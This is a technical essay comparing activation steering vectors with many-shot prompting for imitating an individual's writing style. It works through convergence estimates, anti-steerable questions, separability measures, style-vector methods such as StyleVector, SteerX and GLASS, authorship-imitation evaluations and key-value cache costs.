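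The five-exemplar vector is a small version of the remedy suggested earlier for the weak many-shot persona vectors. It brought no clear improvement, but five exemplars may be too few, and Braun notes that the format of the test questions may have favored vectors built from filled-in answers.

### How quickly the vector settles

Braun measured convergence on the simplest prompt type, the bare question with its answer filled in. Averaging the differences from 500 pairs gave a reference vector for each behavior. Braun then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size, and compared each subset's vector with the reference. For most behaviors, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. With 5 to 30 pairs, vectors for the same behavior varied widely between draws. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the measured agreement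 is slightly too high.

How many examples a steering vector needs before it stabilizes depends on how much the individual difference vectors vary in direction. For the most steerable behaviors, a single difference vector was about twice as long as the mean vector. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, because the difference vectors pointed in many directions and largely canceled when averaged.

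These ratios give a rough estimate of the number of pairs needed. Let the average have length 1 and a single difference length 2. By Pythagoras, the part of the difference at right angles to the average has a squared length of 2² − 1 = 3. Averaging n independent pairs divides this by n, so the cosine with the vector that unlimited pairs would give is about

cosine = 1/√(1 + 3/n)

For a single difference of length 4, the 3 becomes 4² − 1 = 15.

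| Pairs | Differences twice as long as their average | Differences four times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The office manager could check her own folder by splitting its 200 emails in half and building a vector from each half. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.9, then by the same reasoning the vector from all 200 would have a cosine of about 0.97 with the vector that unlimited emails of the same kind would give.

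But a vector can stabilize after a few examples and still steer badly. When the prompts had an instruction before the question and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most behaviors, yet these vectors were no more reliable than the rest. The differences were probably similar because similar instructions preceded every question, so the average captured the instruction's effect precisely. High similarity among the manager's emails could likewise come from a signature they all share.

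### Averaging more pairs and lengthening the prompt

Averaging more pairs makes a steering vector's single direction more precise, but once the vector has settled, another hundred pairs hardly change it. In many-shot prompting, a longer prompt gives the model more examples to use. On most of the classification datasets that Bertsch and colleagues used, accuracy was still rising after a few hundred examples.

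The difference matters most for rare behavior, such as the manager's three refusals. With 2,000 emails instead of 200, refusals would still make up 1.5% of the average, but the prompt would contain thirty of them.

More pairs may also let a user steer more strongly. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied the number of examples used to build each vector and illustrated the result with a vegan persona on Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths. Those built from more examples kept improving as the strength rose, and they ruined the text only at higher strengths.

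The estimate above suggests two reasons. First, if the differences are four times as long as their average, the off-target part of a ten-pair vector is 1.22 times as long as its useful part, compared with 0.27 times for 200 pairs, and raising the strength multiplies both parts. Second, the ten-pair vector is about 1.5 times as long overall, so the same strength setting pushes the activations further. Some of the apparent gain in tolerance may therefore come only from the vector being shorter. Consistent with this, Bas and Novak found that the raw difference shrank as they added examples.

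### Questions that steering pushes the wrong way

A test question is anti-steerable if steering lowers the log-odds of the target answer. Braun and colleagues found that about a third of all questions were anti-steerable. The share ranged from 29% to 43% across the seven prompt types and from 3% to 50% across behaviors. On the six most steerable behaviors, between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions were anti-steerable, and steering raised the average log-odds by 2.12 to 3.15, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 8 to 23. On the six least steerable, about half of the questions were anti-steerable, roughly what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behavior.

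The share of answers that steering spoils must be smaller than these figures, because a question counts as anti-steerable even if its log-odds fall from 5 to 4.9 and the model still gives the target answer.

Part of the problem is the answer format. Tan and colleagues found that some behaviors were easier to steer when the target answer was Yes, or when it was option B, even though they had balanced these choices in the examples. Suppose steering adds 0.4 to the log-odds of the target answer but also adds 1 to the log-odds of Yes over No. Questions with Yes as the target gain 1.4, and those with No lose 0.6. If there are equal numbers of each, the average gain is still 0.4, but half of the questions move the wrong way. This bias explained much of the variation for some behaviors but left most of it unexplained for others.

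How well steering works seems to depend more on the behavior than on the model. The ranking of behaviors by steerability was similar for Llama and Qwen, with a correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues also applied vectors under instructions they hadn't used to build them. Steering usually carried over but became weaker on average, and it carried over better when the model already behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. This is a drawback because people mostly steer a model to get behavior it doesn't normally show.

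Steering can also fail because someone adds the vector at the wrong layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) argues that tests at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when a strong intervention exists at another. It proposes measuring how well the individual differences agree at each layer before steering, then searching where they agree most. The objection applies to Braun's experiments, which used only layer 13, but that choice had a basis in earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who tried every layer of the same model and found that the best one hardly varied between behaviors.

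### Separation as a warning sign

Braun and colleagues found that a vector works better when the target and contrasting activations are well separated along it. They measured separation with the discriminability index:

d′ = distance between the two means / typical spread within each group

The typical spread is the square root of the average of the two variances. Suppose the positions along the vector are as follows:

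| | Contrasting examples | Target examples | Distance between means | Spread | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Behavior B | −2, 2, 6 | 1, 5, 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

Suppose also that the model shows the behavior whenever the position is above 3.5, halfway between the means. Steering with a strength of 1 adds 3 to each position. For behavior A, the contrasting examples move to 4, 5 and 6, so all three cross 3.5. For behavior B, they move to 1, 5 and 9. The first stays below 3.5 and the last was already above it, so steering changes only one answer in three.

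Overlap explains why steering may leave an answer unchanged, but not why it may push the answer the wrong way. Braun attributes this to some behaviors having no single direction. If the difference for one question points against the average of the others, adding the average may move the answer to that question away from the target. Across the 36 behaviors, better separation and closer agreement among the differences were each associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

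*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) repeated the test on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. It defines steerability as the rise in log-odds per unit of steering strength. Its main measure, the squared length of the vector divided by the total variance within the two groups, correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. A longer vector could score higher on steerability simply because it changes the activations more at the same strength. However, the average cosine between the individual differences and the vector, which ignores length, correlated almost as well, at 0.63 to 0.82.

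Bas and Novak report the opposite result for open-ended writing. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The correlation between separation and success was −0.045, and with 50 behaviors that makes a true correlation much above 0.25 unlikely. But they measured separation as the raw difference between the groups, without dividing by the spread, and behaviors A and B are identical on that measure. Their result is therefore evidence against using raw distance, but it doesn't settle whether d′ would predict success in open-ended text. The manager could calculate d′ for her emails in a few minutes. A low value would be a reason for doubt, but a high one wouldn't guarantee good drafts.

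In Bas and Novak's tests, how well steering worked depended heavily on the kind of behavior. They compared it with a one-line description of the role, such as "You are" followed by the persona. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and the description scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and the description scored 89.1. Steered answers were also less relevant to the question, averaging 44.0 compared with 78.6 or more for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that steering brings out dispositions the model already has but can't supply knowledge about a particular person. That is a bad sign for using steering to imitate the manager, who is also a particular person.

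### Adjusting the strength to the context

Some failures may come from using the same strength everywhere. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a fixed direction d but calculate the strength from the current activation h at each layer and token:

h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d

Gradient training sets the weights c and the constant c₀ to make a few sample answers more probable, without changing the direction.

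In the two-number example, the first number stood for the manager's clipped manner and never rose above 6 in her emails. If d is (1, 0) and training has set the strength to 5 minus the first number, activations with first numbers of 2, 4 and 6 receive strengths of 3, 1 and −1, and all end at 5. A fixed strength of 3 would move them to 5, 7 and 9, so two of the three would overshoot. Because the calculated strength can be negative, it could in principle correct the steering on an anti-steerable question.

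Hsu and colleagues tested the method on 11 tasks, with 50 test prompts each. Most tasks used 200 labeled prompts to find the direction and ten sample answers to set the strength. With difference-of-means directions, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Fixed strength | Strength set by context |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 77.5% |
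| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.8% | 58.6% |

The gains varied widely across tasks. With directions from a more elaborate method, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step mathematics, but only from 86% to 87.5% on positive sentiment. On ornate vocabulary, the task closest to personal style, accuracy fell from 81.75% to 77%, a drop well within the variation between models. A fixed strength seems adequate for a broad change in style, so this method is unlikely to help the manager much.

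The training also contributes much of the effect. With a random direction, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 24.7% at a fixed strength and 63.1% when the strength was trained and varied with context. But this method replaces one setting with thousands of trained weights per layer, so it no longer uses the examples without optimization. It matched or beat two forms of fine-tuning on the three larger models, and setting the strength took minutes, while a search over fixed strengths took an hour or more. Hsu and colleagues report average accuracy on each task, so we can't tell from their results whether fewer individual questions moved the wrong way.

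*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the model's internal activations to predict, before the model has finished its answer, whether a steering attempt will succeed. A user could then abandon an attempt early if it is likely to fail, but the vector would be no better.

### Whether long prompts backfire too

The many-shot studies in the earlier sections report averages and don't count the questions on which exemplars lower the probability of the target answer. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, the exemplars may have corrected 40 answers in every hundred and made none worse, or corrected 50 and made 10 correct ones wrong. Per-question counts may exist elsewhere, but without them it would be unfair to hold a 33% backfire rate against steering while assuming that prompts never backfire.

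In the few-shot tests by Li and colleagues, exemplars sometimes lowered GPT-J's accuracy, so they must have made it miss at least some questions that it answered correctly without them.

For the personas that Bigelow and colleagues tested, the average probability of the persona's answer is high with 128 exemplars, which limits how often a long prompt can fail. If that average is 98%, at most 4% of questions can have a probability below one half, because each of those questions falls more than 50 points short of 100% and the average shortfall is only 2 points.

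A direct test would need only the procedure Braun and colleagues used. Someone would record the log-odds for each of the 500 test questions without exemplars, after 250 exemplars, and with a vector built from the same 250, then count the questions whose log-odds each method moved the wrong way. Repeating this with several random draws of exemplars would show whether the same questions fail each time. Llama 2-7B-Chat wouldn't be suitable because its context window leaves only 16 tokens for each exemplar, too few for most questions. Any of the newer models that Bhattarai and Alhanai tested would be better.

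## Imitating an ordinary person's writing

A multiple-choice question has a target answer, so a researcher can count how often steering moves a model away from it. Because a drafted email has no target answer, researchers studying personal writing have to decide what counts as a good imitation before they can compare a prompt with a steering vector.

Wang and colleagues began with raw samples in the prompt. They collected texts by 400 people: 150 email writers at the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. GPT-4.1 summarized each test text. The model being tested then received the summary, a target length and five other randomly chosen texts by the same person, and was told to write the piece in that person's style. Each model produced over 40,000 texts.

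### Four ways to score an imitation

The researchers used attribution to evaluate style. They trained a classifier on texts by everyone in a genre and used it to rank the people most likely to have written each imitation. An imitation succeeds if the person it imitates is in the top five.

Verification, which judges whether two texts share an author, compared each imitation with the real text that GPT-4.1 had summarized.

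Style distance relies on explicit counts, such as how often someone uses pronouns, emotional words or particular punctuation. The researchers built a profile of each person from these counts and measured how far an imitation lay from it, using the Mahalanobis distance. If the counts vary independently, the formula is

distance = √(sum of ((count in the text − person's average) / person's standard deviation)²)

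Suppose the office manager averages 8 words per sentence with a standard deviation of 1, and 120 words per email with a standard deviation of 40. A draft that averages 11 words per sentence and is 140 words long has a distance of √(3² + 0.5²), or about 3.04. Nearly all of that comes from sentence length, because hers varies so little.

The last measure is GPTZero, which detects machine-written text. It can show whether an imitation passes as human writing, but not whether it could pass for the work of a particular person.

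On real texts, verification was right for 88% to 91% of pairs, depending on the genre, and attribution put the right person in its top five 80% to 96% of the time. Between 69% and 82% of real texts were closer to their own author's profile than to anyone else's. GPTZero classified at least 99% of the real texts as human.

### Emails compared with blogs

With GPT-4o, five samples raised verification from 85.0% to 96.2% on emails but only from 8.2% to 19.4% on blogs. Gemini-2.0-Flash shows a similar contrast:

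| Genre | Verification, no samples → five | Attribution, no samples → five | Classified as human, no samples → five |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93.9% → 97.4% | 87.7% → 92.2% | 0.4% → 20.5% |
| Emails | 86.0% → 96.4% | 28.9% → 59.6% | 1.9% → 54.3% |
| Forum posts | 53.3% → 65.9% | 19.1% → 35.6% | 1.2% → 20.8% |
| Blogs | 10.4% → 21.3% | 19.6% → 44.3% | 0.8% → 18.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the form of the writing. News articles and work emails follow conventions that a model has already learned, while blogs and forum posts are informal and vary more.

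The high email score also depends a lot on content. GPT-4o's imitations passed verification 96.2% of the time, more often than the verifier judged real pairs of emails correctly (88.9%), because each imitation covered the same matter as the email it was compared with. Even when the model had no samples of the person's writing, 85.0% passed. A score above 95% should therefore not reassure the manager much, since a model can get most of it without her folder.

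The measures give conflicting results on blogs. In a follow-up with three models and five random samples, only 19.4% of imitations passed verification, yet 82.7% were closer to the right blogger's profile than to any other, compared with 81.9% of real posts from a larger set of bloggers. Perhaps a model can pick up punctuation and pronoun habits from five posts, while the verifier also responds to subtler features. A study that used only one of these measures could therefore rate the same imitations as very good or very poor.

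### Choosing samples and adding more

The follow-up also varied the number of samples from two to ten, with each larger set including the smaller ones, and none of the four measures changed much. But ten samples is not a many-shot prompt, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. A slow gain would also be hard to detect over so short a range. If each doubling added one point, going from two samples to ten would add 2.3 points, and going from ten to 200 would add another 4.3.

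Samples on the same topic as the new text made attribution much worse. Attribution fell from 69.3% with random samples to 36.0% on emails, and from 43.9% to 22.1% on blogs. This matters for the steering studies below because most of their prompts contain texts a search program picked for similarity to the request.

Matching the samples to the length of the new text raised the share of forum posts that GPTZero classified as human from 10.9% to 51.5%, but lowered the share closest to the right profile from 71.8% to 56.6%. Giving the model the opening of the real text, up to 50 words, raised the share of emails that passed as human from 36.8% to 46.5%, but the part the model then wrote passed verification less often (90.6% instead of 95.4%). So if the manager types the first line herself, she may get a draft that sounds less robotic but is no closer to her own style.

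### Newer models and copied sentences

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer models on Amazon reviews. From 2,144 reviewers, they picked the 100 with the most consistent style, which should have made imitation easier. For each reviewer, every model received three reviews and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. The models were not given a summary of a real review, so shared content could not inflate the score as it did for the emails.

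They measured similarity with an authorship embedding, a list of numbers that a network trained on many authors computes from a text. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The average distance was 0.197 between reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. A cutoff of 0.265 best separated the two groups, and an imitation succeeded if its distance from the samples was below that cutoff.

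Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never did. Claude's average distance was 0.377, so its imitations were about as far from the target's reviews as a stranger's reviews are. The GPT, Grok and DeepSeek models averaged more than 0.43, which is further than a stranger's reviews. These models' own writing habits seem to have outweighed the samples, although an embedding trained on human writing may also place machine-written text oddly.

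Gemini led, but it also copied heavily from the samples. To detect near-copies, the researchers compared sentences by their trigrams, or runs of three words. One sample contained "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". These sentences share five of their ten distinct trigrams, so their overlap (the Jaccard score) is 0.5. With a simple prompt, Gemini's reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, while Claude's contained 11. When the researchers compared two sets of reviews by the same person, they found 58 identical sentences in total across all 100 people.

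A longer prompt with advice on style and a strong warning against copying changed little. Gemini still reproduced 690 sentences, and its success rate rose from 29% to 36%. Claude's rate rose from 2% to 3%, and Grok's fell from 3% to zero.

Copying would distort a comparison between a 200-email prompt and a steering vector, because the prompt gives the model thousands of sentences to reuse and the vector gives it none. A style score rewards that reuse. Some repetition is authentic, though, since the manager surely has stock phrases. A fair test would count the copied sentences in each set of drafts and compare that with how often she repeats herself in her own emails.

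### Prompts with more than ten samples

Few studies use more than ten writing samples. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave five excerpts per author to two models of about 8 billion parameters each. They scored the models' headlines, paper titles and tweets by word overlap with the real text.

Their results suggest that five excerpts leave out some of what a model can learn from an author's writing. On paper titles, Qwen3-8B scored 0.311 with five excerpts and 0.399 after fine-tuning on the author's examples. In earlier work they cite, readers judged that a model fine-tuned on an author's full corpus matched the author's style closely. A large body of writing seems to contain usable information about style, but these results don't show that a model can extract it from a prompt.

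*MIRROR* (2026) comes closer to a many-shot prompt for personal writing. Its full-history setting puts everything the user has written for a task into the prompt, in the original order, and keeps only the most recent texts if the history is too long. Each text appears with its input, such as a review with its product description. For a user with 200 old reviews, this is a 200-shot prompt. But the number of examples depends on how much each person wrote, so results from this setting alone can't isolate the effect of the last hundred texts.

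*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) reports how much of the gain from a full history a shorter context keeps, which is the recovery ratio applied to prompts. It finds that about 5% of the text can match the full history. However, its judge model only had to pick which of four ready-made responses suited the user. One sentence can reveal that someone is vegetarian, but a person's writing style is spread over everything they write.

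The blog data that Wang and colleagues used would support a proper test. The half set aside for training and samples contains about 250 posts per blogger, averaging a little over 300 words each. Assuming four tokens for every three words, one blogger's posts would total around 105,000 tokens and fit in the context windows of many current models. The same half of the Enron data has only about 26 emails per person.

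### Building a style vector

Like many of these studies, Zhang and colleagues used two collections of personal writing tasks, LaMP for short texts and LongLaMP for longer ones. For a user who writes news headlines, their method, StyleVector, works as follows:

1. For each past article, GPT-3.5 writes a neutral headline to set against the user's own.
2. The model reads the article followed by the user's headline, and software records the activation of the last token at one layer. It does the same for the article followed by the neutral headline.
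3. As for any difference-of-means vector, the software averages the differences over all past headlines and adds the result while the model writes a new one.

This simple average compared well with vectors from logistic regression and principal component analysis. The researchers chose the layer and the strength on separate validation data. Steering worked best from about layer 15 onward in the 32-layer model. Recording at the last token of a finished text may have weakened the vector, since that position did poorly in tests by Ye and colleagues.

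One user in the headline data wrote about child safety and often put "Tips for" or "What Parents Need to Know" after a colon. For an article on teenagers and the internet, the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". When the researchers had GPT rewrite the user's old headlines with exclamation marks and computed a new vector from them, the model's next headline ended with an exclamation mark. They also found clusters of users with similar vectors, including one whose users began headlines with a number and ended them with a note such as "(PHOTOS)".

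These examples show that a vector can reproduce conspicuous habits, but many people share such habits, and an instruction could easily describe them. The manager's way of softening a refusal is a harder test.

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 0.01 megabytes per user. The LoRA adapters that Zhang and colleagues trained for comparison took up 17 megabytes each, and the stored texts for a retrieval system took up 0.10 to 0.83 megabytes. Preparing a vector took 12 to 27 seconds per user, compared with 62 to 132 seconds for an adapter and about one second for retrieval.

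The vector was not always faster to use than a prompt with two retrieved texts. The average time per request was:

| Task | Two retrieved texts | Style vector |
|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 18.9 s | 15.6 s |
| News headlines | 12.5 s | 10.3 s |
| Paper titles | 9.5 s | 10.5 s |
| Product reviews | 8.2 s | 11.8 s |

### Two retrieved texts as the rival

Zhang and colleagues measured word overlap with what the user actually wrote. The scores below are ROUGE-L scores, based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The retrieved texts were found by Contriever, the better of two search programs on most tasks.

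| Task | Average past texts per user | No personalization | Two retrieved texts | LoRA | Style vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 120 | 0.2056 | 0.2035 | 0.2038 | 0.2060 |
| Reddit posts | 50 | 0.1299 | 0.1256 | 0.1303 | 0.1361 |
| Product reviews | 34 | 0.1380 | 0.1391 | 0.1364 | 0.1448 |
| News headlines | 287 | 0.0398 | 0.0403 | 0.0407 | 0.0411 |
| Paper titles | 90 | 0.1086 | 0.0919 | 0.1100 | 0.1366 |
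| Tweets | 18 | 0.2506 | 0.2571 | 0.2341 | 0.2827 |

The vector did best on all six tasks, but it used each user's whole history, while the prompt contained only two texts. The search program also chose those two texts by content, the selection method that produced the worst imitations for Wang and colleagues.

The paper's percentage gains are relative to the model without personalization, so they overstate the lead over other methods. For headlines scored with METEOR, a measure that also credits word stems and synonyms, the reported gain is 2.5%. The vector scored 0.0809 and the best rival 0.0807, a lead of 0.2%. (This ignores a printed 0.7910 for one LoRA variant, almost certainly a misprint for 0.0791.) The correction is proportionally smaller on other tasks, with the ROUGE-L gain falling from 12.8% to 10.0% on tweets and from 25.8% to 24.2% on paper titles.

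Word overlap is a poor measure of style in any case. Suppose the manager really wrote "Quick one: can you resend the March invoice?" and a model produced these two drafts:

| Draft | Words | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would be grateful if you could kindly resend the March invoice" | 12 | 5 | 2 × 5 / (12 + 8) = 0.50 |
| "Quick one: where's that bill?" | 5 | 2 | 2 × 2 / (5 + 8) = 0.31 |

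The first draft scores higher, though only the second sounds like her.

Length also affects the score. A ten-word headline that shares four words in order with a real ten-word headline scores 0.40. If the model adds thirty words of explanation, the score drops to 0.16. The headline scores in the table are all near 0.04, so Llama-2-7B-chat, the 2023 model behind these results, may often have added such explanations. A vector could then raise the score just by making the model stop sooner. This might explain part of the large gain on paper titles, although the published scores aren't enough to confirm it.

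### Testing the vector on top of a prompt

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, gave every personalized method the same two retrieved texts. They also left those texts in the prompt while they steered, so their results show whether the vector adds anything to a very small prompt. They used two newer models and the 100 users with the longest histories for each task. The METEOR scores were:

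| Model and task | No personalization | Two texts in the prompt | Same prompt plus StyleVector | Same prompt plus SteerX vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reviews | 0.1911 | 0.2090 | 0.2099 | 0.2140 |
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit posts | 0.1649 | 0.1913 | 0.1896 | 0.1940 |
| Qwen3-14B, reviews | 0.1884 | 0.2184 | 0.2199 | 0.2191 |
| Qwen3-14B, Reddit posts | 0.1952 | 0.2221 | 0.2148 | 0.2154 |

StyleVector added at most 0.0015 to the prompt's score and lowered it on both Reddit tests. Unlike in the older Llama results, two texts in the prompt helped on every task. The comparison puts the vector at a disadvantage, because a vector from two texts is very noisy. Still, it suggests that the vector's earlier lead depended on its much larger history, the older model's poor use of examples in its prompt, or both.

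SteerX tries to build the vector only from those words that reflect the user. For each token in an old text, the software compares its probability with and without the user's other texts in the prompt:

effect = log p(token | other texts) − log p(token | no other texts)

If the manager's other emails raise the probability of "Quick" at the start of an email from 2% to 20%, the effect is ln(10), or about 2.3. If they raise the probability of a word like "the" from 30% to 33%, the effect is about 0.1. The method keeps tokens whose effect exceeds a threshold, either 0.7 or 1.0 depending on the task. A language model turns those tokens into a short description of the user, and software computes the vector from the description and the original text.

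The test finds words that a person's other texts make more predictable, including words about favorite topics. If half of the manager's emails are about invoices, her other emails will raise the probability of "invoice" too. Zhao and colleagues write about preferences, which reasonably include favorite topics, but for imitating style, this leaves unwanted content in the vector. When two texts are retrieved, the test also has only one other text to represent the person.

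Combining SteerX with context steering gave the highest METEOR scores for both models and both tasks, reaching 0.2329 for Qwen3-14B on Reddit posts. Context steering changes the model's output scores instead of its activations. It computes each output score with and without the examples, then adds λ times the difference to the score with examples. For instance, if the log-odds of a clipped opening are −1 without examples and 0 with them, steering at λ = 0.7 raises them to 0.7. The chance of a clipped opening is then 27% without examples, 50% with them, and 67% with steering. Context steering amplifies the prompt's effect and can't replace the prompt, but its formula allows more than two texts in the prompt.

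The paper's summary figures make the gains look larger than they are. It reports an average improvement of 57.8% over no personalization for Qwen3-8B on Reddit posts. That average includes BLEU, another overlap score, which rose by 189% from only 1.1 out of 100. The other three measures improved by 14% on average.

### What the neutral text fails to cancel

Subtracting a neutral text from the user's text should remove the topic, since both respond to the same input. But GPT wrote the neutral text, so every user's vector will also contain an unwanted component, the general difference between human writing and GPT's.

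An invented example with two numbers shows the problem. The first number stands for writing like a human, the second for writing in a clipped manner:

| User | Vector against neutral text | After subtracting the average user's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped writer | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Wordy writer | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Average writer | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |

All three vectors in the middle column point in much the same direction. Each could bring a model's text closer to its user's by making it less like GPT's, without capturing much of the user's own style. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell users' texts from neutral ones by their activations, and the classifiers scored above 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They take this as evidence that the activations encode personal style, but a general difference between users' texts and neutral ones could produce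 the same result.

If steering each user's drafts with another user's vector hardly lowered the scores, that would show that the vectors contain little that is personal. The manager could avoid this problem by using her colleagues' emails on similar subjects as the contrasting set, which would cancel out whatever all human-written office emails have in common.

### Sparse features and local vectors

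*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* proposes GLASS, a method that tries to separate style from content with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing, so a habit of tone and a topic would have different features.

GLASS builds a global vector and a set of local vectors for each user. To build the global vector, it converts the activation of every token in the user's texts into features, averages the features and converts the average back into an activation. Averaging gives little weight to a topic that appears in only one text but preserves habits that recur. To build the local vectors, GLASS groups the user's past requests by their words and computes a contrastive vector for each group. The manager might get one vector for chasing payments and another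 for arranging meetings. For a new request, GLASS uses the global vector and the local vector of the nearest group.

Local vectors could help with the manager's three refusals, which barely affect an average over 200 emails. If the software put the refusals in their own group, that group's vector would reflect only refusals, but it would be noisy because it would come from just three emails.

The tests used Llama-3-8B and 200 users. The ROUGE-L scores were:

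| Task | No personalization | Five random exemplars | StyleVector | GLASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.131 | 0.105 | 0.152 | 0.164 |
| Paper titles | 0.388 | 0.138 | 0.394 | 0.430 |
| Product reviews | 0.073 | 0.061 | 0.121 | 0.129 |
| Reddit posts | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.095 |

GPT-5, used as a judge, also rated GLASS highest, though still much closer to generic than to a convincing imitation. On a scale from 1 (generic or unrelated) to 5 (strongly aligned with the user), GLASS scored 1.99 to 2.16, StyleVector 1.85 to 2.02 and the five-exemplar prompt 1.16 to 1.27.

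Adding five examples of a person's titles to the prompt cut the score on titles by almost two thirds, which is hard to believe. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Qwen3-8B scored 0.311 with five excerpts on the same kind of task, more than twice Llama's score here. The model and the users differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest a fault in the setup. Perhaps Llama kept writing after its title, adding more questions and answers in the pattern of the prompt, which would sharply lower its word overlap. Whatever the reason, beating this prompt is little evidence that a method would beat a working one.

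The amount of history also had an oddly small effect on headlines, where GLASS scored 0.158 with one past text, 0.164 with five and 0.162 with ten. One past text gave about 82% of the gain from five, or (0.158 − 0.131) / (0.164 − 0.131). A headline of about ten words can reveal very little about a person, so most of the gain probably comes from something that any user's headline would supply, such as the general form of a headline.

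The case for sparse features is somewhat better. On paper titles, using an average of ordinary activations as the global vector scored 0.383, slightly below no personalization, while using an average of sparse features scored 0.406. The researchers also changed the topics and lengths of the texts in users' histories, and vectors from sparse features lost less of their effect than conventional ones. The features seem to filter out some content, but a higher overlap score doesn't prove that what remains is personal style.

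### Whether any comparison is matched

The three steering studies differ in how they divided the user's texts between the prompt and the vector:

| Study | Texts in the prompt | Texts behind the vector | Role of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (StyleVector) | 2, chosen by topic | The whole history | Replaces the prompt |
| Zhao and colleagues (SteerX) | 2, chosen by topic | The same 2 | Added to the prompt |
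| *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (GLASS) | 5, drawn at random | 5 | Replaces the prompt |

None of these studies is a matched many-shot comparison. GLASS comes closest in design because, according to the paper, all methods used five past texts. But five texts make only a few-shot prompt, and this one apparently malfunctioned. It is also unclear how GLASS can sort five texts into groups and have enough in each to build a local vector. SteerX used the same texts for both methods but never tested the vector alone.

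Prompts with few examples are still common. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) gives all its personalized methods the same four retrieved texts. This makes the comparison between those methods fair, but a vector that outperforms a prompt with four texts may still do worse than a prompt with 200.

The steering studies also provide no direct evidence about email. Zhang and colleagues and *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* both left out the email tasks in LaMP and LongLaMP because the messages are private, and SteerX used only reviews and Reddit posts.

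A many-shot effect would be easier to detect in blogs than in work emails. With five samples, GPT-4o's emails already passed verification 96.2% of the time, so another 195 samples could add at most 3.8 points, while its blog posts could improve by more than 80. The blog data would also allow a matched test, in which someone puts 200 of a blogger's posts in the prompt, builds a vector from the same 200, and scores both sets of imitations for verification and copied sentences. Using other bloggers' posts as the contrasting set would keep the general difference between human and machine writing out of the vector.

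## What 256 examples cost on every request

A matched test would also have to report cost, the main objection to many-shot prompting. Suppose the office manager's folder has grown to 256 emails of 400 tokens each, or 102,400 tokens in total. The price of using them as a prompt depends mainly on whether the model has to reprocess them for every request.

### Reading the emails and writing the draft

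A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill it processes the whole prompt, and during decoding it writes the answer one token at a time.

Attention works with three lists of numbers for each token. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* describes the query as what a token needs from its context, the key as what the token represents, and the value as the information it can pass on. To write a new token with query q, an attention head computes

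weight of token j = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens so far)

output = sum of (weight of token j × vⱼ)

where kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of each list. A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so nothing the model writes later changes the keys and values of the emails. The model can compute them once and keep them. This store is the key-value cache.

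Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. A head stores a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers for every token, at two bytes per number:

32 × 8 × (128 + 128) × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

This matches the 0.125 MiB per token that Xiao and colleagues give. The manager's 102,400 tokens therefore take up 13.4 GB, compared with about 16 GB for the model's 8 billion weights. A steering vector for this model has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes. One token of email takes up as much memory as 16 vectors, and the whole folder takes up as much as 1.6 million.

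### What a developer charges

People who use a commercial model don't see this memory, but they pay for it. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* gave these rates for Claude Opus 5.5:

| Operation | Price per million tokens | Price for the 256 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Reading without a cache | $4.00 | $0.41 |
| Writing to the five-minute cache | $5.00 | $0.51 |
| Writing to the one-hour cache | $8.00 | $0.82 |
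| Reading from either cache | $0.20 | $0.02 |

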